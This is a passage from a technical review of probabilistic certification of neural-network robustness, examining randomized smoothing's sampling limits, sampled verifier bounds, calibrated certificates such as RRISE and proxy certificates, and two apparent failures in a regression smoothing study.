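The theorem requires a valid upper bound on L, but the experiments use an estimate from gradient ascent, which can be too low. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge this and call the resulting radii an approximation. I think the estimates also cover too small a region. The theorem's L has to hold everywhere the noise can reach, and noise with σ = 0.12 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7, but the local estimates cover only a ball of radius 0.15 around the input. Even the exact constant for that ball would not be enough.

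A product bound would give a real guarantee. LiResNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network, has a reported product bound of 6 and a local estimate of 4.8 when trained with noise of 0.5. With L = 6, the gain at p = ½ is still about 8%. For an ordinary ResNet-110 trained with the same noise, the product bound is 9.7 billion and the local estimate is 19, so the provable gain is zero. The improvement is available mainly for networks that already have a usable Lipschitz certificate.

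### What the samples cost

Suppose all n noisy copies get the same class. If p were below α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would have a probability below α, so the program can use α^(1/n) as its lower bound on p. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ. Even a base classifier that returns the same class for every input gets only this certified radius, although its true radius is infinite.

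More samples raise the limit very little. A million samples raise it to 4.34σ, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. Higher confidence lowers the limit only slightly. With 100,000 samples, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes it from 3.81σ to 3.63σ.

The limit changes which noise level is best. The table gives radii for the two-neuron network at x = 0, where the smoothed answer actually changes at 1.53 for all three noise levels.

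| σ | Radius from the exact p | Typical radius from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.95 |

Less noise gives a tighter certificate when the class probabilities are known exactly. When they are estimated from samples, however, σ = 0.25 gives the loosest certificate, because the vote is unanimous and even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ. More noise raises this limit but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers on unperturbed images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

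With several classes, one can also use the probability of the runner-up:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This can certify a prediction even when p_A is below ½. If p_A = 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.05, the radius is 0.75σ. But the program must now bound several probabilities at once, and the choice of runner-up class also depends on the samples. Delattre and colleagues found that earlier papers had split α between only two bounds, which makes the real failure probability higher than the stated one. Dividing α by the number of classes is safe but wasteful for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their method uses a first round of samples to group the unlikely classes, and then typically needs only three to five bounds.

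Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with randomized smoothing, but the method certifies more images than deterministic methods do. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report a certified accuracy of 56.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, with 2,000 runs of the network per image. BRONet, a deterministic method that needs one run per image, reached 40.7% at almost the same radius.

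### What the failure probability covers

For any fixed input, including one designed by an attacker, randomized smoothing returns a false radius with probability at most α, where the probability is over the sampled noise. This requires fresh noise for every query, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could search for an input on which those samples produce a false radius. An attacker can also submit many inputs, and at α = 0.001 a thousand submissions may produce one false certificate on average.

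An unlucky sample doesn't always make the radius false, because the formula's slack can absorb the error. For the two-neuron network at σ = 1, the radius would be false only if the program estimated p to be above 0.937, when its true value is 0.875. With 100,000 samples, that is an error of about 60 standard deviations.

PT-LiRPA, described in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), uses random sampling inside a verifier to narrow the ranges that linear bound propagation needs for the hidden neurons. It runs the network on random points from the perturbation ball and estimates each range from the resulting values. A sampled range can never be wider than the true one, so the relaxation may exclude values the network can actually produce.

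A 1942 result by Wilks provides the basic guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the points in the ball give outputs outside the estimated range. For one end of a range, 4,603 random samples give 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the points have outputs beyond it. But an attacker doesn't pick points at random. Suppose a neuron computes 10,000 · max(0, x − 0.9999) for x between −1 and 1. Its output is zero on 99.995% of the interval and rises to 1 at x = 1. There is a 79% probability that all the samples miss the rise, in which case the estimated range contains only zero. Wilks's guarantee still holds, because the violations make up only 0.005% of the interval, but an attacker can pick x = 1 and get an output outside the range.

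Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't limit how large a violation can be. They add two theorems from extreme value theory to bound the error in the estimated extremes. As with CLEVER, such results depend on values near the extreme that the samples may never have reached. With at least 99% confidence, the method reports perturbation sizes up to 3.62 times those from worst-case verifiers. Some of that gain probably comes from removing slack, but an unsound bound would also produce larger numbers. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal verification for problems that verifiers can't settle, which seems the right use for it.

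### Calibrated certificates

Other methods keep the smoothed classifier but avoid most of the sampling by using conformal calibration. This technique uses held-out examples to set a safety allowance that a new example from the same source exceeds only with a chosen probability.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict p from the clean input. It then compares the surrogate's predictions on held-out images with lower bounds on p from sampling, and chooses an offset δ that covers most of the overestimates. The radius for a new image is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the surrogate's prediction. Each new image needs one run instead of 10,000, and the share of images that are correct and have a positive certified radius stays within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary smoothing. Because of the preparation, the method saves computation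 overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

The stated probability covers the noise, the calibration images and the new image together, and the main results allow a failure probability of 25%. The sampling baselines got the same allowance, so the comparison is fair. On CIFAR-100, RRISE correctly classified and certified 33.9% of the images. The theorem alone allows overestimates of p on up to a quarter of all images, and these could be among the 33.9%, though the actual rate of overestimates may be much lower.

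The guarantee doesn't hold when an adversary chooses the input, because it assumes that the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker can search for an image on which the surrogate overestimates p by more than δ. Park and colleagues also certify only that the smoothed classifier is constant in the ball, but the user receives the surrogate's answer, which may change there.

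The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues account for an attacker. They approve a prediction if it passes a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold. Calibration limits how often the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped. Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the smoothing bound to this error rate to cover perturbed inputs. With σ = 0.5 and perturbations of up to 0.14, a false-approval rate of 2.7% on noisy clean inputs can rise to at most 5%. The bound carries over from single inputs to the average because it is a concave function of the rate, which is also why Chu's concave certificates work.

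The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights and chooses the perturbation after seeing the image, but it doesn't cover an attacker who also chooses the image, for example by starting from an unusual photograph. It is an average over calibration sets, so a particular set can give a higher error rate. It also doesn't hold separately for each class.

On ImageNet, the test approved 56.1% of the inputs, while full smoothing certified 70.1%. The certificate took one run instead of 1,950, although finding the majority class took another 50. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so up to 9% of the approvals could be false at that approval rate. Using full smoothing whenever the test declined raised the share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 runs. The extra 2.3 points are inputs that smoothing alone could not certify, so those approvals have no individual certificates.

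| Method | What is random | Failure probability in the main results | What an adversary may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Noise | 0.001 | The input |
| PT-LiRPA, by Wilks's result | Points sampled from the ball | at most 0.01 | Nothing |
| RRISE | Noise, calibration images, new image | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Proxy certificate | Noise, calibration images, clean new image | 0.05 | The perturbation, but not the image |

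### Two exceptions in a regression study

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* applies smoothing to a network that predicts the angle of a rotated digit. The smoothed prediction is the average output under noise, and the certificate guarantees that it moves by at most 10°. In the simplest version, with output variance C and tolerance ε, the radius is

r = σ √ln(1 + ε²/C).

Also using the slope of the smoothed function and the limits on the output makes the certificate tighter. With each method at its best noise level, including the slope raised the mean certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210.

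The study calls 98 of its 100 certificates sound. For the other two, its attack reported failures at 0.39 and 0.65 times the certified radius. The paper attributes both to sampling error, on the grounds that up to five failures in 100 are expected with 95% confidence intervals.

The count does fit, but that argument works only if every failed interval produces a visibly false radius. Since the attack distance is typically more than three times the certified radius, most failed intervals would go undetected. The study's tests on simple two-dimensional functions support this. They used 90% confidence, so up to six of the 60 certificates could have relied on failed intervals, yet none exceeded the numerically computed true radius.

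The size of the exceptions is also hard to explain by sampling error. A ratio of 0.39 means the certified radius is 2.6 times the attack distance. In the variance-only formula, a small radius becomes 2.6 times too long only if the estimated variance is less than a sixth of the true variance. The study checked convergence on only one image of a digit, where 10,000 samples brought the radius within 5% of its large-sample value.

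I think a more likely cause is that the certificate and the attack measure different functions. The certificate uses the ordinary average of the predicted angles, while the attack averages them around the circle. If half the noisy predictions are 179° and half are −179°, the ordinary average is 0° and the circular one is 180°. An attack on the circular average therefore doesn't refute or confirm a certificate for the ordinary one. This also weakens the evidence from the 98 passes, at least for digits whose predictions spread across the ±180° mark. The 95% is uncertain too, because the intervals are only approximately valid for finite samples and the estimated mean has no interval.

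So the two cases don't refute the method, but they aren't clearly within the failure rate it allows either. One could check them by measuring the ordinary average again, with fresh noise, at the two perturbations the attack found. If it moves by clearly more than 10°, those two certificates are false. Repeating the certification of the same two images many times would then show whether the method is at fault. False certificates should appear in at most 5% of the repetitions if the cause was bad luck, but in most of them if the method contains a mistake.

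The average ratio of 3.4 excludes the 18 images where the attack reached its limit of 5. The study's mean radii imply that those 18 have an average certified radius of about 0.2, so their ratios average at least 24. Including them raises the average ratio over all 100 images to at least 7.
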